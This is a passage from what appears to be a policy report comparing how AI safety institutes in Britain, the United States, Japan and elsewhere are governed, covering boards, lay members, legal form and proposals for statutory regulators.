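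Unlike the chair of a company, Hogarth does not lead a board that can dismiss the chief executive. According to the advertisement, which does not mention the chair or the advisory board, the two co-leaders are jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation. Civil servants recruit the director. The budget comes through the department, and a minister can change the remit, as Kyle did.

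Hogarth and the board can presumably comment on the research programme, warn that a test is unsafe or urge the directors to publish something. They can also use their contacts, which may help a lot when the institute needs a favour from an AI company. But their role is advisory, because the government has published nothing that gives them the power to stop a test, order the release of a report or overrule de Zoete.

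The arrangement is not unusual for a unit inside a department. Building Digital UK, which subsidises broadband, became part of DSIT in November 2025 and kept an advisory board. DSIT's July statement describes that board as purely advisory and outside the department's formal governance, but says that serious concerns are escalated through the department's audit and risk committee.

### Whether any member was lay

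The taskforce announced the first members of its board in September 2023. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (UKTN, 2023). Others included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth told Computer Weekly that the board brought together "experts from academia, industry and government", with expertise in AI research and national security.

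Bengio and Christiano belong to the AI profession. Keast-Butler was a serving official, so she did not come from outside government. Stokes-Lampard is the hardest to classify. She had no career in AI, so she would count as a lay member under a rule that defined the term only by who is excluded. But she led an organisation of doctors and joined a board of experts, which makes her more like an independent expert from another profession than like Maureen Fisk, the imagined school bus driver.

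The institute's website describes the present board's members as "national security and machine learning leaders" and names only Bengio. If that description is complete, the board has no lay members. A minister could appoint one, since no rule reserves seats for anyone, but there is no sign that any minister has considered it.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. The programme has a separate expert advisory board. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Lincoln as members. All four are computer scientists, which is reasonable for a panel that guides technical research. The board has no role in directing the institute.

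The chair comes from outside government, but he isn't a lay member. A UK government declaration of interests lists Hogarth as a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and as a director or shareholder of six companies. He agreed safeguards against conflicts of interest with the department's permanent secretary. When a House of Lords committee questioned him about his investments in 2023, he said he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions", The Record reported.

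Officials handled Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic in much the same way. Hogarth's outside interests matter less while he only gives advice.

### The case for a startup inside government

According to the institute's website, its founders designed it "like a startup in the government", to combine the authority of the state with the expertise and agility of the private sector.

Speed is the advantage with the best evidence. In September 2023 the taskforce reported that in only 11 weeks it had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. A body that had to wait for its own Act could hardly have started so fast. Cavanaugh and Camilleri have some sharp criticisms of the institute's current strategy, but they still call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models and attracting top technical staff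 on less than private-sector pay. By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

That record shows that a unit inside a department can do the work well, but not that an arm's-length body would do it worse, because nobody has tried one in Britain. The argument from speed is also weaker now. The institute needed to start quickly in 2023, but it now has staff, equipment and methods that it could take into a new legal form.

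Secrecy is another reason for the institute to stay close to ministers. The founding paper argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, someone checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon has to know which of its answers would help. So the institute has close links with the security agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until August 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and returned there afterwards. The director's duties include leading the institute's work with the national security community and advising ministers on urgent decisions.

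Staff at arm's-length bodies can also hold security clearances, so an institute that handles secret material doesn't strictly have to be part of a department. But secrecy makes a governing board harder to run, because lay members would either need clearance themselves or have to leave the room for some of the most important business.

The institute also relies on the government's standing with AI companies. In 2023 the Prime Minister announced that leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models. Narayan was still defending the arrangement in August 2026. In ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, he called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. He added that the government would consider regulation if it proved a better way to get models tested.

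The White House's request the following month to withhold models can support either side of the argument. Ministers handle disputes with foreign governments, and a small independent body might have struggled to settle this one so quickly. But the institute had lost access despite its place at the centre of government.

### Independence from companies and from ministers

Critics of the institute's position have mostly worried about its closeness to industry. Responding to the institute's change of name in February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could allow unready systems to pass as safe. Khlaaf argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

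A House of Lords committee had raised a similar concern about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. The committee recommended stronger governance and transparency at both DSIT and the institute, according to the UK government's reply.

On its website, the institute describes close collaborations with AI companies that give it privileged access to their methods and let it support their decisions on safety. Several of its leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some of these ties are unavoidable, since few people know how to test a frontier model and most of those people learned at the companies that build such models.

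A new legal form alone would do little about these ties. An institute with its own Act and an independent board would still need the companies' goodwill if the Act gave it no power to demand access. Its board might be even more careful not to offend them, because it would have no minister to argue for it. Proposals for a statutory footing therefore need to be judged on the powers they would give the institute as well as on its structure.

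The legal form matters more for independence from ministers. The office that houses the institute is also responsible for getting more value out of AI. Its AI Taskforce exists to promote growth and adoption, and Leung advises both the taskforce and the institute. If the institute found that a popular model was dangerous, the finding would be awkward for the officials who promote adoption. Ministers could respond by changing the institute's priorities.

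There is no public evidence that ministers have suppressed a finding. The government published the directors' blunt November letter to Burnham, which is some evidence against suppression. But the letter helped Burnham, who was warning about the same dangers that week and calling for international action. A letter that contradicted the Prime Minister would be a harder test, because the directors would be civil servants in his own office and he would not be obliged to publish it.

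## The US centre and the Japanese institute: units of a host agency

The US centre and the Japanese institute are each a unit of a host agency, an existing public body with much other work. Neither the units nor their host agencies have a governing board. A single head runs each agency, and the outsiders involved advise or do research.

### Inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology

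The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST keeps official time, calibrates instruments and writes technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity. It is not a regulator, and most companies can choose whether to follow its guidance.

NIST's director is also an under secretary of Commerce, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman on 18 May 2026, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). Raman is the 18th director by NIST's count (2026) and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. He answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President.

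Senators have a say in who runs the host agency but not in who runs the centre, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 without an Act of Congress.

### The change of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

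The centre lost the word "safety" from its name but kept much of its testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and examine whether models helped with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" of this kind and to keep its evaluations unclassified.

He added a more commercial and national mission to that core. The centre would be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign models. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task can conflict with testing, because an official who finds a serious danger in an American model may give an argument to the foreign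 regulators whom the centre is supposed to resist.

Lutnick cited no statute for the change. The announcement attributed it to "the direction of President Trump", and the centre remained within NIST. NIST later wrote, in a summary on its list of the centre's publications, that Lutnick had "re-established" the institute under its new name, a word that makes the change sound more formal than the announcement did.

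Congress has given NIST some duties on AI, including in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. But these duties belong to NIST, whose managers can choose which unit carries them out, so they give the centre no legal protection.

### Another new name in autumn 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order told departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so the order applied the word to many systems that do not fit that definition.

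By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission hardly changed, as the description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page follows Lutnick's 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Some of the centre's older publications still carry the old initials.

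The centre has had three names in three years. Only the 2025 change altered its purpose, and a Secretary's announcement was enough to make that change.

### Its head, staff and money

The centre has no permanent director. It hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson then told Axios that Raman would continue to oversee the centre (*Scoop*, 2026). In November Raman was both its acting director and the head of NIST.

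This leaves one person in charge of both the centre and NIST. If the centre's staff disagree with NIST's leadership, they have no director of their own to argue for them and no board to take the dispute to.

The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The news agency called the centre "tiny" but gave no headcount, and NIST's page on the centre doesn't give one either. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

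### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others told the news agency that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre needs a political backer because it has $10 million and no permanent director, but a backer in the White House would also be well placed to interfere in its work.

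If the account is right, it also shows that being part of NIST gives the centre little protection. NIST has a strong scientific reputation and a Senate-confirmed director, yet an informal request was apparently enough to set up a second line of reporting. There is no law on the centre's governance to prevent this.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems no longer appeared. The quoted claim is too broad, since NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The centre also published draft guidance for comment on 24 November.

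The models named in the US centre's 2026 assessments, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are all Chinese. Publishing the weaknesses of a foreign competitor's product is easy for an agency whose mission includes American dominance in AI standards, so these assessments are weaker evidence of independence than a critical report on a leading American model would be.

### Decisions that bypass the centre

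A board that fully controlled the centre would still not control American policy on testing. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The most capable would become "covered frontier models". Their developers could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

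The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to design this process. They must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the centre. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the order does not list Commerce or NIST among those to be consulted on that decision.

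The order also rules out using this process to create compulsory licensing. A lay board member at the US centre would therefore have no vote on whether a company could release a model, and probably none on whether the government treated it as especially dangerous.

### The consortium of companies and researchers

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought together more than 280 outside organisations to help with its AI research. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, gave it a broader remit that includes promoting American AI, and invited more organisations to join.

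Members work in six task groups. One drafts technical standards, and another shares methods for assessing chemical and biological risks. NIST chooses members, first come, first served, from "technically capable organizations" that send a complete letter of interest. It vets each applicant, which then signs a research agreement.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals cannot join the consortium in a personal capacity, and each person who takes part through an organisation must be named in its agreement. That excludes Maureen Fisk, the imagined school bus driver from Grimsby. Joanne Teale, who represents a union of illustrators, might be able to take part if her union could show some relevant technical ability. NIST welcomes applications from abroad, so being British would not rule the union out.

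Teale would then have trouble reporting back to her members. The agreement limits participants' public statements about the consortium to a short approved statement. They can repost NIST's announcements, but they have to send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. These rules may be sensible for a research partnership, since they stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but they would be strange for people whose job was to bring in a public view and explain the body's work to the public.

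Companies can also work with the centre individually. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, signed a research agreement with it in February 2025. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

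The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government must "ultimately make the policy decisions". Nobody involved had the job of giving a lay opinion on how much risk to accept for a useful answer.

Members of the public have one way to respond to the centre's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. Fisk could comment, but NIST would decide what to do with what she said, and the subject is hard to discuss without some training in experimental design.

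### NIST's Visiting Committee

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology is the closest thing NIST has to a board. It reviews the agency's general policy, organisation, budget and programmes, and makes recommendations. It also sends the Commerce Secretary an annual report that goes on to Congress, according to an archived NIST page, *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*. Its members can therefore put criticism before legislators, but they can't make NIST act on it.

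Under NIST's charter for the committee, the director of NIST appoints the members and so chooses who reviews the agency. Members must have "established records of distinguished service" and be eminent in fields such as business, research, engineering, labor, education or the environment. Together they must represent a cross-section of American industries.

Someone from outside technology could qualify, such as a prominent trade union leader or head teacher who might bring a useful view of how AI affects people's work or schooling. But the charter requires the director to apply a test of eminence to everyone. Fisk would fail it, and most lay members of British health regulators probably would too. At the March 2026 meeting, Boeckl (2026) introduced two new members, an associate professor at North Carolina State University and the interim president of the University of Florida.

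The committee does hear about the centre. At its June 2025 meeting, NIST's slides (2025) described Lutnick's plan to recast the institute, which he had already announced, and linked to the press release. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, appeared in another NIST presentation (2026), which listed the centre's priorities, including the spread of AI through the American economy, competition with China and the secure use of American systems.

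Members could have objected on either occasion, and some may have. A governing board would have had to approve the plan before the announcement, or at least had grounds to object that it had not been consulted. The Visiting Committee also reviews all of NIST, from manufacturing to quantum physics, and the centre is a very small part of that.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress itself created a committee with more room for public views. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Secretary to establish the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The committee's subjects include research, the workforce, and whether the government is properly addressing ethical and legal questions.

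The Secretary appoints the members after consulting other senior officials. Under the Act, the members should bring a broad range of expertise and perspectives from universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. The Secretary must also consider recommendations from Congress and from such groups.

This is the most promising of the three bodies for someone outside the AI profession. A disability rights campaigner with no programming experience could sit on it, but members must be qualified to advise on some aspect of AI, such as its ethics, security or role in education. A campaigner would normally join as an expert or as an organisation's representative, like Teale. The Act does not reserve a seat for an ordinary member of the public.

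The committee also does not direct the centre. It can comment on federal testing policy, but NIST need not follow its advice. It is unclear how active the committee was by late 2026. That autumn, Trump commissioned a report on the risks of AI from a different panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

### What "fairly balanced" means

The Visiting Committee and the National AI Advisory Committee both come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it because agencies were taking advice from hundreds of committees, some dominated by the industries they discussed. The Act generally requires open meetings, public records and a federal official to supervise each committee. The committees can only advise, unless another law or the President gives them more power.

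The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. An agency setting up a committee must explain how it will achieve this balance. The rule may appear to guarantee lay seats, since a panel made up entirely of AI developers would hardly represent a range of views on AI.

The courts have read it much more loosely. In 1983 a coalition of people who relied on federal food programmes challenged a presidential commission on government waste, whose members were nearly all business executives. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the coalition. It reasoned that the commission did not need members who represented people on food aid, because its job was to apply private-sector management to government.

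Six years later the same court heard a case about a committee on bacteria in food. Consumer groups complained that the committee had members from industry, government and universities but no consumer advocate. They lost too. One judge thought the law gave courts no workable standard for judging balance, another thought the committee was balanced enough for its technical task, and the third would have sided with the consumer groups.

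A court would probably see an AI testing committee as more like the food committee than a forum on social policy. If NIST described the committee's function as advice on measurement, it could appoint only measurement scientists from companies, universities and government and have a good chance of defending that choice. A broader function, such as advice on which risks matter most to the public, would make a panel of specialists harder to justify. The way an agency words a committee's purpose can therefore determine who has a claim to sit on it.

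Another limit of the balance requirement is that it covers only committees that advise. If Congress gave the US centre a governing board with real powers, the requirement would probably not apply, and legislators who wanted lay members would have to write their own membership rule. The consortium probably falls outside the requirement too, because its members do research under contract rather than give NIST collective advice.

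### Japan's host agency

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which houses the Japanese institute, also runs national examinations for computer engineers and publishes warnings about security flaws. IPA is an **incorporated administrative agency**, a legal form Japan began using in 2001 to move public services out of ministries. The services became separate legal entities with more freedom over day-to-day management, while ministers kept control of the services' goals.

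IPA is subject to its own Act and to a general Act that covers all such agencies. Under the general Act, the responsible minister, who for IPA is the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, appoints the agency's president and auditors. The president should have advanced knowledge and experience of the agency's work, or otherwise be able to run it properly and efficiently. The minister must try to recruit openly. The president appoints the other executives.

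The minister also sets multi-year goals for the agency, approves its plan for meeting them and assesses its performance every year. Within those limits, the president runs IPA and legally represents it. The other executives work under the president and do not form a board that can outvote the president.

Like ARIA in Britain, IPA has its own Act and is legally separate from its ministry, but it has no governing board. If a Japanese bill gave the AI institute the same legal form as IPA, its host, the institute would have a president and auditors but no obvious place for a lay member such as Maureen Fisk.

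An auditor's post is the most likely way in for an outsider. Auditors examine the agency's accounts and how it conducts its business, and they can take their concerns to the minister. But no auditor's post is reserved for a lay member, and the work would suit Graham Pell, the imagined former finance director, far better than a school bus driver. Auditors also review decisions that other people have already made.

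### Who steers the Japanese institute

IPA houses the institute, but a liaison conference of the ministries and agencies concerned sets much of the institute's direction, with the Cabinet Office coordinating. The participants include the ministries for the economy, communications, foreign affairs and defence, as well as the Digital Agency, the police and public research bodies.

The institute's first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company, Sompo Japan, where she worked on data and AI. Like Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, she was an outsider to government, but she was not a lay person because she had spent her career in the field.

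The arrangement gives officials a place to settle priorities, which they need because a test of a medical chatbot might concern one ministry and a test of hacking skills another. But everyone taking part represents a ministry or a public body, so nobody has the job of pointing out when the ministries agree on something the public would dislike.

Japan could have changed this when it passed its first general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The Act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet, led by the Prime Minister and made up of all the ministers. The Act also requires the government to write a national AI plan and lets it investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it does not impose fines.

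The Act did not make the institute a separate legal body or give it a governing board, and the new headquarters consists of ministers. The first national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, called for a stronger institute. More staff and money would help it test more models, but IPA can hire more people without changing who governs them. It is not clear whether the government has since made plans to change the institute's legal form.

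### Institutes in four other countries

Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France have also attached their institutes to existing organisations, France most loosely. In January 2025 France announced a national institute that would coordinate four public bodies with expertise in cybersecurity, computing and measurement, without creating a new legal entity. Officials from the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and from the economy ministry steer it.

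South Korea is the most useful comparison for the proposals in Britain and the United States because a statute already provides for its institute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute and describes the institute's tasks. This gives the institute a stronger legal basis than the British one has. But the Act does not provide for a governing board with lay members, and the institute began work in 2024 as part of a government-funded electronics laboratory.

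In the table, "not established" means the public evidence does not settle the point. The people named led the institutes early on and may since have left.

| Country | Host | Head | Governing board of its own | Reserved lay seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Not established | None known | None known |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Kim Myung-joo, first director | None known | None known |
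| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Lam Kwok-Yan, head of the host centre | Not established | Not established |
| France | None; a network of four public bodies steered by officials | No single head established | None known; officials steer it | None known |

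## British proposals: from a statutory institute to a separate regulator

Since 2024 politicians, think tanks and campaigners have proposed writing the UK institute into law, turning it into a regulator, or setting up a new regulator beside it. Parliament has passed none of these plans, and none is known to reserve a seat for a lay member. But they differ in who would make the important decisions, which affects where a lay member could have influence.

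### Labour's plan for an arm's-length body

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto. It made a similar commitment that July in its first King's Speech, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

By September the press was reporting that the bill would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an "arm's-length government body". The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, relayed these reports in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper it produced with people from industry, universities and civil society.

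The phrase "arm's-length body" left open what kind of board the body would have. An executive agency is an arm's-length body, and ministers could have created one without a bill. Its board would only have advised the chief executive, as the MHRA's does. A body set up by its own Act could have had a governing board like ARIA's.

In January 2025 the government replied to a report on AI from the Commons science committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, by SCL, an association of technology lawyers, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role with AI developers".

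So the government meant to write the institute into law and keep its work with developers voluntary. A company could presumably still have refused to give the institute access to a model. Parliament could establish the institute in law with a single clause requiring a minister to maintain it, and that clause would not need to provide for a board. South Korea's AI Basic Act takes a similar approach by letting the science minister operate an institute.

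### The Tony Blair Institute's independent adviser

In a paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed giving the UK institute more independence through an Act that would make it an arm's-length technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The body would develop testing methods, promote international standards and help outside assessors check companies' safety practices. It could test models when that advanced the science, but companies would be responsible for showing that their own systems were safe, perhaps by paying private assessors.

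The think tank was firm that the institute should not become a regulator, because it would lose the trust of the companies it worked with. The argument is plausible for a body that sees unreleased models only because their makers allow it. A company has less reason to volunteer a weakness to somebody who can fine it. But drug companies give the MHRA a great deal of awkward data because they cannot sell their drugs without its approval, so a regulator with that kind of power depends less on trust.

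The paper allowed for a regulator to be created later. Its contributors disagreed about whether the government should create one soon or wait for a second bill, and suggested that ministers might hold the powers in the meantime.

They also had in mind what had happened without an Act to an earlier unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had intended to make the centre independent but never did, and the think tank thought it had become less effective as a result. The centre had an advisory board of outsiders, which the government closed in 2023 without needing Parliament's consent.

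The think tank suggested the National Data Guardian as a better model. The guardian publishes guidance on how the health service uses patients' information and is independent of the health department by statute. The guardian cannot punish anyone, because enforcement belongs to the Information Commissioner's Office.

That example doesn't help the case for lay seats, because the guardian is a single person, whom the health secretary appoints to an office Parliament created. The first two people to hold the office under the Act were both psychiatrists. An AI institute set up the same way would have an Act and an independent head, but no governing board for Maureen Fisk, the imagined school bus driver, to join. The think tank's chapter on the institute does not mention a board or lay members.

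Two of its other recommendations would still have helped the public see what the institute was doing. One was for the institute to publish more about its funding and spending. The other was a legal mandate to share relevant information with other regulators and the public, within limits that protected trade secrets.

The paper warned ministers against defining the institute's role only in terms of national security. Five months later Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. A narrower remit makes it easier for ministers to argue that only specialists with security clearance belong on its board.

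### ControlAI's regulator and Lord Holmes's authority

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, took the opposite view on enforcement. It proposed in a policy brief that the institute itself become an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute would set safety standards for frontier models, oversee the companies and enforce the rules.

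The attraction is that the people who find a danger could act on it. At present, if the institute discovers that a model helps with a cyberattack, it can tell the company but cannot stop the release.

But the phrase "an independent regulator under a department" also covers several legal forms. If ministers copied the MHRA's form, a lay board member of the new AI regulator would be an adviser, however strong the regulator's powers over companies. She would have a say in using those powers only if an Act gave them to the board itself. The regulator would now need a different parent department, because the one in ControlAI's plan no longer exists. The Cabinet Office, where the institute is today, also promotes the use of AI.

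Some researchers prefer to keep the two jobs separate. One 2025 proposal was for a new, flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development using broad principles.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a different kind of body, an AI Authority. His private member's bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would have required the minister to create it by regulations. The authority would have checked that existing regulators were dealing with AI and looked for gaps between them. It would not have replaced the UK institute or tested frontier models. The bill left the authority's membership to the minister's regulations.

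Holmes did give the public a role, as his bill would have required the authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement. He was still asking for public engagement in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). After calling for principles in statute and a responsible AI officer in businesses, he told peers, "Crucially, we need public engagement across this."

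Public engagement can reach thousands of people, including some who would never apply for a public appointment, while a board has room for perhaps two or three lay members. But the authority would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. A lay member of a governing board can put an item on the agenda, vote on it, and ask at the next meeting what happened.

Lord Harper, a Conservative like Holmes, opposed a single AI regulator. He supported a short Act that would tell existing regulators to follow common principles. He said peers had still been discussing the Online Safety Act after seven years, and he did not want the same to happen with AI legislation.

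### The bill that did not appear

For a year after its election, the Labour government kept promising a law on AI. When an MP asked whether it would make testing compulsory before release, a minister replied in a written answer in July 2025 that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

In the June 2026 debate, a month before Keir Starmer left office, Harper described the original commitment as dropped. He noted that the only relevant bill in the government's programme was one on regulating for growth, which would let businesses try out new products under supervision. He asked the minister to use the debate's remaining seven minutes to explain the change.

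Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that AI has a wide range of uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. The government therefore preferred to regulate AI where people use it, as Parallel Parliament records. Following the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which they had adopted in January 2025, ministers were working to improve those regulators' skills. In January 2026 they had written to 19 regulators to ask how each would enable safe innovation with AI.

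This is a good reason for leaving medical chatbots to the MHRA, but it does not address the companies that Labour's manifesto referred to. A model that can help somebody plan a cyberattack is dangerous before any hospital or bank buys it, and a regulator that acts only at the point of use acts after the model has been released. Lloyd's answer to that danger was the institute. She told peers that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings, and that the government would give it the funding it needed.

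Parliament did pass one relevant power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that ministers had not used it. The power looks like a poor basis for setting up a testing institute, let alone deciding who sits on its board.

### The human rights committee's single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, proposed a much larger change in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September 2026. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that many regulators dealt with some part of AI but nobody coordinated them, and that developers had too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that used their systems.

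The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) describes the proposed regulator as a single independent statutory body that would take people's concerns about AI, monitor harm, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

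*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a regulator that could pull systems off the market. Any system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before a company could supply it or an organisation use it. Some uses would be illegal, such as inferring people's emotions with software. Very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control, would also be illegal.

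This plan would certainly involve an Act. An independent body that can impose sanctions would probably also have a governing board, as the HFEA does, although the word "independent" does not guarantee one. The committee did not discuss the board's membership in its report summary. It did recommend a public consultation before ministers settled the exact list of banned uses, which would give the public a say once, at the start.

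The case for lay seats is stronger here than in any earlier proposal. The committee was concerned with systems that affect people who never chose to use them, such as software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Maureen Fisk could easily be one of those workers. Her bus company's software might mark her down for braking too often when she brakes because children run into the road outside the school. She would then know something about the system that neither its developer nor a professor of machine learning did.

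The committee also noted that the institute has no statutory powers. A new regulator would have legal powers but would still need somebody to test systems. To enforce a ban on models that can evade human control, for instance, it would have to identify such models, and the institute already tests for this ability. The regulator would have to absorb the institute, rely on its findings or compete with it for the same few experts.

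### *Guardrails for growth*

Two months later Liam Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report focused on frontier models. The committee praised the institute's "invaluable work", which it said had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It wanted both protected and strengthened, but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

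The committee counted ten gaps in the British system. Among them, the government has no legal power to get access to models, companies need not report incidents, and nobody independent verifies their safety claims. There is also no definition of acceptable harm, no power to halt a deployment, and too little protection when a company releases an open-weight model, which it cannot recall because anyone can download and keep a copy.

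One of the committee's worries was that the institute might test a model and judge it unsafe to release, while the company disagreed on the basis of its own tests. Under the voluntary system, the company's view would prevail because it owns the model and has broken no rule.

To fix this, Parliament would have to give somebody the power to stop a release. The committee wanted targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. In its summary, it did not name the body that should hold the new powers. If they went to a new regulator, the institute could remain the government's technical adviser, with the same legal form and still no governing board.

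The committee was more definite on the most political question, which is who decides what risks society should accept. It wrote that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. This is a respectable constitutional position, since voters can remove a government but not a board. But it would leave lay members of any regulator with less to do. They might apply a threshold that ministers had set, but they would have no part in the debate over where to set it, in which the committee had already given experts a place.

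An elected government also represents the public only roughly on a subject like this, because few people choose an MP for their views on how much biological risk to tolerate in a chatbot. A minister could reasonably take the final decision and still want lay members to examine the question in public first and record where they disagree with the specialists.

### The dispute over access to models

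Ministers mainly worry that a law could cause the institute to lose the early access to models on which its work depends. None of their recent objections has been about boards.

The institute's access to models has been a problem almost from the beginning. In 2024 the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to see unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. Either side can leave the arrangement, which works when both gain. The company gets free testing by people who know about weapons and cyberattacks, and the institute gets time to find a weakness before criminals do.

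A third party can also halt the arrangement. In autumn 2026, the White House did so for 17 days by asking American developers to withhold new models. The companies had no dispute with the institute, and Britain had passed no law that they might have objected to.

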